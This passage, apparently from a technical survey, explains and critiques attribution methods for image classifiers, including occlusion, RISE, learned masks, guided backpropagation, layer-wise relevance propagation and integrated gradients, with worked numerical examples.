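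To fix this, Gu and Tresp keep one patch and remove everything else. If a model returns the largest of three inputs, and the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, removing any one of them has no effect, but their method scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For photographs, they enlarge each patch to the full input size, which assumes that the classifier can handle changes of scale and position. Keeping one patch has the opposite weakness to removing one. If a network requires two patterns together, as with GATA and CAGATG in the artificial DNA sequences, neither has any effect on its own.

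### Fill colour and unfamiliar images

A network needs a value for every pixel, so covered pixels have to be replaced with something. The last column of the table shows how the replacement can distort the result. At (0.2, 0.3), covering both pixels in grey raises the score from 0.5 to 1, because grey is brighter than the original pixels and this model responds to brightness. At (1, 1), even covering both pixels has no effect, because grey is just bright enough to keep the full score.

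When a square covers part of a photograph, the score may drop because the object is hidden or because the square itself affects the output. Training shapes a network's output only for images like those in the training set, which rarely contain flat squares with sharp edges. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon".

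In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet images by blacking out patches of 16 × 16 pixels. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little connection with the original class. It made little difference whether the patches came from the most or the least important parts of the image.

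Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the problem, but people could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred images, so blur leaves information behind. The bias appeared at every patch size from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for the largest patches.

These experiments usually hid many patches at once, so they may overstate the problem for a single grey square. In a more relevant test, Jain and colleagues took 21,634 photographs of people and other objects, blacked out the people, and checked whether the network still listed the same other objects. The ResNet-50 changed its list more often than a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. The fill can therefore affect the output even when it covers one natural part of a scene.

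Jain and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. Missing patches disturbed this network much less, but any map made from it describes the retrained network, not the original.

### Prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf and colleagues replaced the fixed fill with plausible image content. Their method, prediction difference analysis, builds on a 2008 technique by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. In place of one colour, it tries several possible contents for a patch and averages the resulting probabilities:

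p(c | patch unknown) = sum over possible contents *v* of p(v | rest of image) × p(c | image with v in the patch)

Since nobody knows the exact distribution of the contents given the rest of the image, Zintgraf and colleagues approximated it from the immediate surroundings. They placed each 10 × 10 patch in a 14 × 14 window and drew ten samples from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the pixels around the patch. They then compared the odds of the class, p/(1 − p), before and after:

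weight of evidence = log₂ odds(c | image) − log₂ odds(c | patch unknown)

For example, if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the weight of evidence is 3.2. When the probability is close to 1, a small change in it changes the odds a lot, which makes small effects easier to see. The weight is positive for evidence that supports the class and negative for evidence against it. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face was evidence for the correct class, while parts of the body were evidence against it, probably because they supported the second most probable class, "white wolf".

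Samples that matched their surroundings gave maps more concentrated on the object than samples taken from the same position in other photographs. Matching samples also change what the map measures, because a patch scores highly only if it affects the output and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A patch of stripes in the middle of a zebra may get a low value because the samples replace it with similar stripes.

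The method is slow. A 10-pixel window has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions on a 224-pixel image, so taking ten samples at each position requires 462,250 forward passes. One image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. Gu and Tresp point out that the method still removes one patch at a time, so filling the patch with more realistic content does not solve the redundancy problem.

### Learned masks

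Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimisation procedure choose which parts to hide. A mask *m* gives each pixel a value from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept). In the "deletion game", the procedure looks for a small deletion that destroys the classification, by minimising

f(x under mask m) + λ × Σ(1 − mᵢ)

Here *f* is the probability of the class, and λ sets the penalty for deleting a pixel. The goal of the "preservation game" is to find the smallest part of the image that is enough to keep the probability high.

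The two games treat redundancy differently. With two white pixels in the saturation example, the deletion game has to remove both, so its best mask marks both, while the preservation game has to keep only one, and either will do. The search for the best mask follows the gradient, which is zero when both pixels are fully visible, so it would get stuck if it started from the complete image. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a circular deletion in the centre, large enough to remove nearly all of the class probability.

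Without restrictions, the procedure exploits odd behaviour in the network. In one photograph it drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalised abrupt changes in it, shifted it randomly by a few pixels, and blurred the deleted areas instead of filling them with a colour. Computing each mask took 300 steps. Unlike plain occlusion, the method needs the model's gradients.

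Researchers can check the result by editing the photograph. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. When they looked through the training images for the class, spoons seemed more common than jars.

A sliding square sometimes located objects better than learned masks did. One test counted a map as a hit if its highest point lay on the labelled object. On about 20,000 photographs, the learned masks hit 37% of the time and ordinary occlusion 45%. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the masks' lower score to the penalties, which work poorly for small objects. But the masks produced more accurate boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs.

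The choice of λ also affects the size of the mask. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removed this choice by fixing the area. It found the best mask for each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and reported the smallest that kept the full class score. If the optimisation succeeds, no smaller mask of the permitted shapes and areas can keep that score. Each optimisation took 1,600 steps.

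Fong and colleagues also tested whether the score rises steadily as the area grows, and it did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They take this as a sign that networks usually accumulate evidence piece by piece. However, they used only six areas, so an image for which 10% was enough passed automatically because there were no two smaller areas to compare.

The fill remains a concern for learned masks. When Jain and colleagues used black as the fill to learn masks for a ResNet-50, removing the highlighted patches changed the predictions no faster than removing random ones. But the test also replaced the removed patches with black, which disturbs the network wherever the patches are, so the result does not show that the masks were wrong.

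### Random masks: RISE

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many regions at once and at random. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with probability one half. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which gives it soft edges, shift it by a random amount, and multiply the image by it. The value of a pixel is the average class probability over the masks that keep it:

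RISE(i) = average of f(x × M) over masks M that keep pixel i

The enlarged masks also contain values between 0 and 1, so the calculation is a weighted average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) places RISE in a common framework with other removal methods and gives the same interpretation.

Random masks handle redundancy better than a single square. The earlier example with two white pixels shows this if we add a third pixel that doesn't affect the score. The score is 1 unless the mask hides both white pixels, so it is always 1 when the mask keeps either of them. When the mask keeps the third pixel, the score is 1 in three cases out of four. The RISE values are therefore 1, 1 and 0.75, and the two pixels that matter get the highest values. An irrelevant pixel still gets a value above zero, so only the differences between values are informative.

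For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks with VGG-16 and 8,000 with ResNet-50. For comparison, they slid a 64-pixel square across the image in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 441 passes. RISE did better on their deletion and insertion tests, which hide or reveal pixels in order of their importance on the map. Its maps can still be noisy, especially when objects vary in size, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many masks.

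In one example, a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and RISE traced this to a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, but they did not check.

Each RISE mask blacks out about half of the image, so the method depends heavily on how the network handles unfamiliar images. The masks' soft edges may help, but Jain and colleagues found that a related method, LIME, is very sensitive to the fill colour. LIME also hides random combinations of regions, then fits a weighted sum to the scores. When Jain and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the most important patches for one colour matched those for another hardly better than randomly chosen patches would.

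### Searching for regions in 2026

Recent methods use the results of earlier tests to decide what to cover next. A greedy search divides the image into regions, tries each one, keeps the best, and then tries all the others in combination with it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, describe a scoring rule for such searches that rewards a set of regions both for producing the output alone and for destroying it when removed:

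F(X) = G(X) + G(all regions) − G(all regions except X)

Here *G* is the model's output when only the given regions are visible. With the two white pixels and an irrelevant third, choosing the first white pixel gives F = 1. Adding the second white pixel raises F to 2, because removing both drops the score to zero, while adding the irrelevant pixel instead leaves F at 1. The second white pixel would not increase *G* alone, so a search that used only *G* could rank it with the background.

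In a greedy search, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of regions. PhaseWin needs fewer tests because it scans all the remaining regions only occasionally, discards those with a small effect, and compares the most promising ones in small groups. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 64 regions and a ResNet-101, a greedy search takes about 4,080 forward passes and PhaseWin about 1,750.

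A greedy search can also miss regions that are useful only in combination. TRACE, the same paper's method, addresses this by testing random sets of a fixed size, then favouring the regions that appear in the best sets when it draws the next ones. Starting the greedy search from TRACE's result slightly improved the insertion score on images that the ResNet-101 classified correctly, from 0.841 to 0.848. Insertion scores favour these methods because the search itself looks for regions that raise the output quickly.

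For very large images, Danese and colleagues search from coarse to fine. They cover each square of a 4 × 4 grid in turn, split the squares with the largest effects into quarters, and repeat. If they split the same number of squares at each level, doubling the side of the image adds one level to the search, while ordinary occlusion with a fixed square size needs four times as many forward passes. On microscope slides of one billion pixels or more, the method needed a median of 176 forward passes, including 127 with random masks to rank the areas the search had not refined. Ordinary occlusion with 224-pixel squares would take 14,401 passes for a slide 26,880 pixels a side.

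Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss redundant evidence. If a slide contains two tumours in different squares and either is enough for the diagnosis, covering one may have little effect, so the search may not examine either square more closely. In their tests on slides with marked tumours, the maps ranked a tumour patch above a normal one about 95% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary occlusion. An earlier coarse-to-fine method, h-Shap, reached 92%, and the difference between 92% and 95% was not statistically significant.

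## Guided backpropagation and other methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation and similar methods are much faster than occlusion because they need only one backward pass. Unlike the gradient method, they change the rules that carry the signal back through the network. These methods produce clean outlines where gradient maps show speckle. But because their maps are not derivatives of the score, we need a separate argument to establish what they measure.

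### Three rules for the ReLU

The oldest of these methods is the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus used to see what pattern in an image caused a strong response in a feature map. They keep one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and run the layers in reverse. At each max-pooling layer, the signal returns to the positions that held the largest values, which the network stored in "switches" during the forward pass. A ReLU then removes negative values, and flipped copies of the filters map the result to the layer below. Zeiler and Fergus include the ReLU because feature maps are never negative in the forward pass, and they want the reconstructed maps to be non-negative too.

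Simonyan and colleagues noticed that this procedure is closely related to backpropagation and differs mainly at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal through a ReLU if the unit was active in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network passes a signal if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) required both conditions and called the result guided backpropagation. Their network had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. Guided backpropagation produced sharp images for its higher layers, where the deconvolutional method had produced nothing recognisable.

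A small network shows how the rules differ. It has two inputs and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

S = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃

At x = (3, 1), the hidden units receive 2, 1 and −2, so h₁ and h₂ are active and h₃ is not. The score is 2 × 2 − 1 + 0 = 3. The backward pass sends the output weights 2, −1 and 1 to the hidden units as signals, and each method lets a different set of them through.

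| Method | A signal passes if | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Map for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit was active | 2 | −1 | 0 | (2, −3) |
| Deconvolutional network | the signal is positive | 2 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | both | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, −2) |

If the weight on h₂ changes from −1 to −100, the score falls from 3 to −96 and the gradient becomes (2, −102). The guided map is still (2, −2), and the deconvolutional map does not change either, because both methods discard the negative signal whatever its size.

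Springenberg and colleagues discard negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation of the unit they want to visualise. This makes sense for finding the pattern that excites a neuron, but it is harder to justify for explaining a class score, which depends on evidence both for and against the class.

### What the sharper pictures are good for

Zeiler and Fergus successfully used the deconvolutional network for its original purpose. One feature map in layer 5 responded to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background. Pictures of the first two layers of an earlier network showed that its filters left a gap in the range of detail they covered, and that moving them four pixels at a time caused artifacts. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels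 and the step from four pixels to two, and the new network classified images more accurately.

The case for guided backpropagation was mainly visual. To compare it fairly with the deconvolutional network, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network and also tried a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation produced cleaner images in both cases.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, measured how well the maps locate objects. They used each map to start GrabCut, an outlining algorithm, on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-marked outlines. They scored each result by dividing the area it shared with the hand-marked outline by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, the gradient map scored 57%, the guided rule 56% and the deconvolutional network 48%. A fixed blob used for every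 photograph scored 46%.

The guided maps were much sharper than the gradient maps but no better at finding the object. GrabCut may be part of the reason, since Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that it works better with a diffuse map than with one that marks only the edges. The blob's score also shows how much GrabCut can do with very little information, which makes Simonyan and colleagues' earlier success at finding objects less impressive.

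### Why the maps resemble the photograph

A map that explains one neuron should change when the backward pass starts from another. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from the most active neuron, a random neuron, and a random mixture of all neurons, each time using the active ReLUs and pooling switches recorded from the same photograph. The maps barely differed, especially when the backward pass started in a late layer.

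They conclude that the record of the forward pass largely determines the picture. They compare this record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Phase gives each wave's position and amplitude gives its strength. If random numbers replace the amplitudes but the phases stay the same, the edges of the original image are still recognisable. Similarly, the switches and active ReLUs record where filters responded, but not how strongly.

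Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried eight combinations of backward rules. They got clear edges only when they removed negative signals. Using the record of which ReLUs were active made the pictures sharper, and the pooling switches mattered less.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why this happens. They started with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. For one small patch of the image, the argument has three steps:

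1. A filter is active if it points roughly the same way as the patch, when both are treated as lists of numbers.
2. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters that have positive output weights.
3. Random filters lean away from the patch equally often in every direction, so their sideways parts cancel and the sum points along the patch.

For example, let the patch be (1, 0) and let the active filters be many copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1), with output weights of +1 and −1 equally often. The filters with positive weights average (1, 0), the patch itself. Putting these recovered patches together gives approximately the original image, whichever class the calculation starts from. In the gradient, the positive and negative weights cancel, leaving only noise.

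This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In a network without convolution, where every hidden neuron is connected to the whole image, 70,000 neurons gave a worse reconstruction than 64 convolutional filters.

The theory also explains why the deconvolutional network depends on max-pooling. Without pooling, the method adds up active and inactive filters, which point in all directions and cancel. Max-pooling tends to select positive values, which come from active filters, so it mostly limits the sum to those filters.

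For a trained network, whose weights are not random, Nie and colleagues describe the result as partial recovery of the image. Filters that detect edges remove smooth patches, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The remaining outline can look like a good explanation because it shows the object without the background.

Their argument that the choice of class hardly matters in a trained network is weaker. They compared the weights of two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, found similar distributions, and inferred that the two neurons would give nearly the same map. But two neurons can have the same distribution of weights even if those weights are arranged quite differently.

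Nie and colleagues' direct measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and found that the distance between the two maps was much larger for gradient maps than for guided or deconvolutional ones. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

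Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change even in gradient maps when they changed the neuron. Both findings can hold if the speckle changes from class to class but stays on the same object. Two gradient maps may therefore look alike to a person even when the distance between them is large.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) introduced RectGrad, a later method designed to keep the sharp pictures and restore the dependence on the class. It passes a signal back only if the signal multiplied by the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. The paper shows that a threshold of zero gives the positive part of the guided map multiplied by the image. Tests with altered images seemed to show that higher thresholds made the maps depend on the class, but later experiments found that RectGrad is also insensitive to the later layers.

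### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, changes the backward pass for a different purpose, which is to divide the score among the pixels. In the method's original paper, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call each neuron's share its relevance. The output starts with relevance equal to the score. Each neuron then distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

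Rᵢ = sum over neurons j of (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the output of neuron *i* multiplied by its weight to neuron *j*, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions plus any bias. The central requirement, called conservation, is that the relevances in every layer should add up to the score.

In the small network above, h₁ contributes 4 to the score of 3 and h₂ contributes −1, so these are their relevances. Unit h₁ received 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 2, so it passes 4 × 3/2 = 6 back to x₁ and 4 × (−1/2) = −2 back to x₂. Unit h₂ passes its −1 back to x₂. The map is (6, −3), and its values add up to the score of 3.

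Bach and colleagues stress that conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives shares that add up to the score but all have the same sign, so the map can never show evidence against a class.

They argue that LRP measures contribution rather than sensitivity. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class, and negative relevance marks evidence against it. The method needs no second image for comparison. It also needs no derivatives, so it works on classifiers with abrupt steps. In one demonstration, an older kind of classifier based on counts of local features learned to detect polygons in pictures that could also contain circles. The maps were positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere. A good map should show this pattern if the classifier had learned the task as intended.

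### The ε rule and gradient × input

Dividing by zⱼ produces very large shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 10 and −9.9, the sum is 0.1 and the shares are 100 and −99 times its relevance. The ε rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 50 and −49.5 times the relevance, but half of the relevance is lost. Biases also absorb or add relevance, so conservation is only approximate in most networks.

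Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP is the same as gradient × input when all the nonlinear units are ReLUs and ε is negligible. Shrikumar and colleagues had shown this earlier for the basic rule. The methods match because LRP multiplies the signal at each unit by the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, the same as the derivative. In the small network, multiplying the gradient (2, −3) by the input (3, 1) gives (6, −3), the same map as before.

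If there are no biases, the map also adds up to the score.

Because ε-LRP equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, it has the same weaknesses, including missing evidence whose effect on the class score has saturated. This weakens part of the developers' case for it. ε-LRP needs no second image for comparison, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that it shares gradient × input's implicit reference point of zero.

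The equality does not hold for other nonlinear units. A sigmoid, for example, returns about 0.5 for an input of 0.01. LRP therefore multiplies the signal by about 50, although the derivative there is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, and suggested that these large ratios were responsible.

### The αβ rule

Bach and colleagues' other rule avoids division by a small sum by handling positive and negative contributions separately. In today's notation, as in *EVO-LRP* (2025), it is

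Rᵢ = sum over neurons j of (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative contributions and their totals. One common setting, α = 1 and β = 0, counts only positive contributions and is also called the z⁺ rule. Another, α = 2 and β = 1, counts negative contributions too. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both settings to study systems that learn to act from images.

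The αβ rule does not always conserve relevance. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) shows that conservation requires every neuron to have both positive and negative contributions, a condition the literature usually leaves unstated. In the small network, h₂ has only one input, whose contribution is positive. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₂ receives a relevance of −3 but passes on twice that, −6. The map is (12, −12), which adds up to 0 instead of 3. Giving each neuron its own α and β fixes this, because h₂ then passes on −3 and the map becomes (12, −9).

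The z⁺ rule has a different problem. In the small network it gives (3, 0), or (−96, 0) when the weight on h₂ changes to −100. Scaled for display, the two maps differ only in sign.

Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules can also give relevance to an input that has no effect. A simple example is the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂). If neither pixel is negative, the score equals x₁, so x₂ has no effect. At (1, 1), gradient × input gives (1, 0), but the z⁺ rule gives each pixel one half, because it includes the positive path from x₂ and leaves out the negative path that cancels it. Guided backpropagation returns (1, 1) for the same reason.

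### Why the later layers stop mattering

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why rules that keep only positive contributions give nearly the same map for every class. At each layer, the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix, a table of numbers giving how much of each neuron's relevance goes to each of its inputs. All the entries are zero or positive, so each multiplication is a kind of averaging, and repeated averaging removes the differences between the classes' starting relevances.

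For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron passes 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second. The table shows the results from two opposite starting points, which could represent two different classes.

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
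|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the two are almost indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix whose output always points in the same direction. The conditions rule out, for example, neurons with no overlap in their inputs. The last layers, which decide the class, can then change only the overall size and sign of the map. The gradient's matrices contain negative numbers, so it does not converge in this way.

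Convolution slows the convergence, since each neuron is connected to only part of the layer below. To measure the convergence in practice, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances in a late layer with two unrelated sets of random numbers and propagated both back to the image. They repeated this with five sets for each of 200 images. For most of the methods they tested, the cosine similarity of the two results was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The main exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input.

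For example, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps from VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues suggest few people had noticed the problem because most images in the standard datasets show only one object.

Including negative contributions doesn't necessarily prevent convergence. The αβ rule still converged with α = 2 and β = 1, and much larger values prevented this but made the maps noisy. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided backpropagation also ignores the later layers, but for a different reason. It discards negative signals at every ReLU, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices.

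Many LRP users combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), for instance, applies the ε rule to the final fully connected layer and the αβ rule to the convolutional layers. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations are more faithful in practice than any single rule, and LRP maps often score well on deletion tests.

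Sixt and colleagues found that combining rules solves only part of the problem. In VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, changing the class could make a region of the map brighter or darker but could not change the details within it. A combined map may therefore distinguish a cat from a dog elsewhere in the photograph, but not show which features of the cat's face led to its label. In a ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converged across the whole image.

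### Scores for pixels, or a filtered picture?

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule. All three remove negative terms, which brings the signal in each layer closer to the activations from the forward pass. A closer match in one layer tends to lead to a closer match in the next, so the map ends up resembling the image. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with one of these rules in more and more layers of VGG-16, the map grew steadily more similar to the image.

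They tested their explanation against Sixt and colleagues' by setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero. This removed much of the maps' content, which they take as evidence that the top layers can matter. But zeroing so many weights can leave neurons with no inputs in common, a case that Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes, so both explanations may be right.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that guided maps show the information a network uses, and are not scores for individual pixels. As evidence, they made guided maps from the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and fed them back into a ResNet-18 as images. The network was more likely to have classified a photograph correctly when its map had much the same effect on the output as the photograph itself, so the maps could help predict errors. But because a guided map is partly a copy of the photograph, the test may mainly measure how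 well the network handles a picture without its colour and background.

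## Integrated gradients and the choice of a baseline (2017)

Guided backpropagation and LRP each began as a rule for the backward pass, and researchers worked out later what the rule did to the map. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) instead began by listing properties that any attribution should have, which they call axioms, and then built a method that has them. They started from axioms because none of the tests they considered could separate three possible causes of a map's poor result: the method, the model, and altered images unlike anything in the training set.

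Their method, integrated gradients, adds up derivatives while a baseline image, usually black, changes gradually into the photograph.

### The formula

The value for pixel *i* is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂xᵢ at the image x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here *S* is the class score, *x* is the photograph and *x′* is the baseline. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- **x′ + α(x − x′)** is an image partway between the two. It is the baseline when α is 0 and the photograph when α is 1. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness.
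- **∂S/∂xᵢ** is the sensitivity of the score to pixel *i* in that partway image.
- **The integral** averages this sensitivity over all values of α from 0 to 1.
- **xᵢ − x′ᵢ** is the distance the pixel travels, which turns an average sensitivity into a contribution.

The two-pixel example, S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), shows how integrated gradients handles saturation. If both pixels are white and the baseline is black, the image a fraction α of the way from the baseline is (α, α). Both derivatives are 1 until the pixels add up to 1, at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. Each pixel's value changes by 1 along the path, so the map is (0.5, 0.5). These values add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the white and black images. The gradient, gradient × input and covering one pixel at a time all gave (0, 0) for this image.

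Integrated gradients also corrects the opposite error, attributing too much to an input. For the unit ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input assigns 10.01 to an input of 10.01, although the output is only 0.01. Integrated gradients assigns 0.01, because along the path from zero the derivative is 0 until x reaches 10 and 1 for the remaining 0.01.

In a linear model, the derivative is the weight *wᵢ* everywhere, so the formula reduces to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ. The 2018 paper on randomized weights gives half of this product, which must be a mistake, because the values would then add up to only half of the change in score.

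### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues treat two axioms as fundamental. One is **sensitivity**, which requires that if the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a nonzero value. The gradient fails this requirement wherever the score has saturated. A companion to sensitivity requires a value of zero for any pixel that doesn't affect the score.

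**Implementation invariance** requires the same map for any two networks that give the same score to every possible image, even if their layers differ. Training can produce different sets of weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues see no reason for the map to depend on which set it produces.

**Completeness** requires the values to add up to S(x) − S(x′). For integrated gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the score of the partway image. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

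g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ

because each pixel moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients. The corners of the ReLU do no harm if the path only crosses them at isolated points.

Completeness implies sensitivity. If only one pixel differs from the baseline, the others don't change along the path and get zero attribution, so that pixel's attribution must equal the whole change in score.

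### How many steps the sum needs

A computer approximates the integral with an average over *m* intermediate images, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend adding up the values in the map, comparing the total with S(x) − S(x′), and using more steps if the two are not close.

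In the two-pixel example, ten evenly spaced steps ending at the photograph give each pixel 0.4, because only four of the ten images come before the corner. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, and with 100 steps it is 0.98. With a baseline of zeros, a single step at the photograph gives gradient × input, as Sarpong and Commey point out. A correct total is necessary for an accurate map but does not guarantee one, because errors in different pixels can cancel.

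Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used 500 steps with Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They plotted the class score along the path and found that it rose quickly at small values of α and then levelled off, so the large derivatives came from very dark copies of the photograph. Using these copies is how the method avoids saturation, but it also means the map largely reflects how the network recognises an underexposed picture.

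### Why black objects vanish

The baseline is the method's main weakness. A pixel that equals the baseline gets zero importance, however strongly the network depends on it, because its value doesn't change between the baseline and the image. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale are therefore missing from the map. Sturmfels and colleagues show that a baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. They also describe a medical model that has correctly learned the danger of low blood sugar. If the baseline is zero and a patient's reading is zero, the reading gets no importance, although it would be fatal.

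They acknowledge that this is partly intended, since a baseline stands for the absence of information and a map should not highlight what is absent. But black in a photograph can be either missing light or the colour of the object. A baseline of zeros is not always black, and for Simonyan and colleagues' network it is the average training image.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because an attacker can slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, details of the microscope could appear in the map. A black image and random noise both meet the two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues favour black because it may show edges more cleanly, a reason based on the map's appearance rather than its faithfulness.

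This advice settles little, as a small example shows. Suppose a network detects dark objects on bright backgrounds with the score S = x₂ − x₁, where x₁ is the value of a pixel in the object and x₂ the value of a pixel in the background. For a black object on a white background, the score is 1.

| Baseline | Its two pixels | Its score | Value for object | Value for background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
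| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One random image | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Farthest possible image | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The black, white and grey baselines all have a score of exactly zero, yet black puts all the importance on the background, white puts it all on the object, and grey divides it equally between the two.

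The baseline also affects what the sign of an attribution means. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive values and their interiors negative ones, from which they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. But relative to black, a negative value means that brightness at that pixel lowered the output. The network may therefore have used the interiors too, treating darkness there as evidence of disease.

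### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

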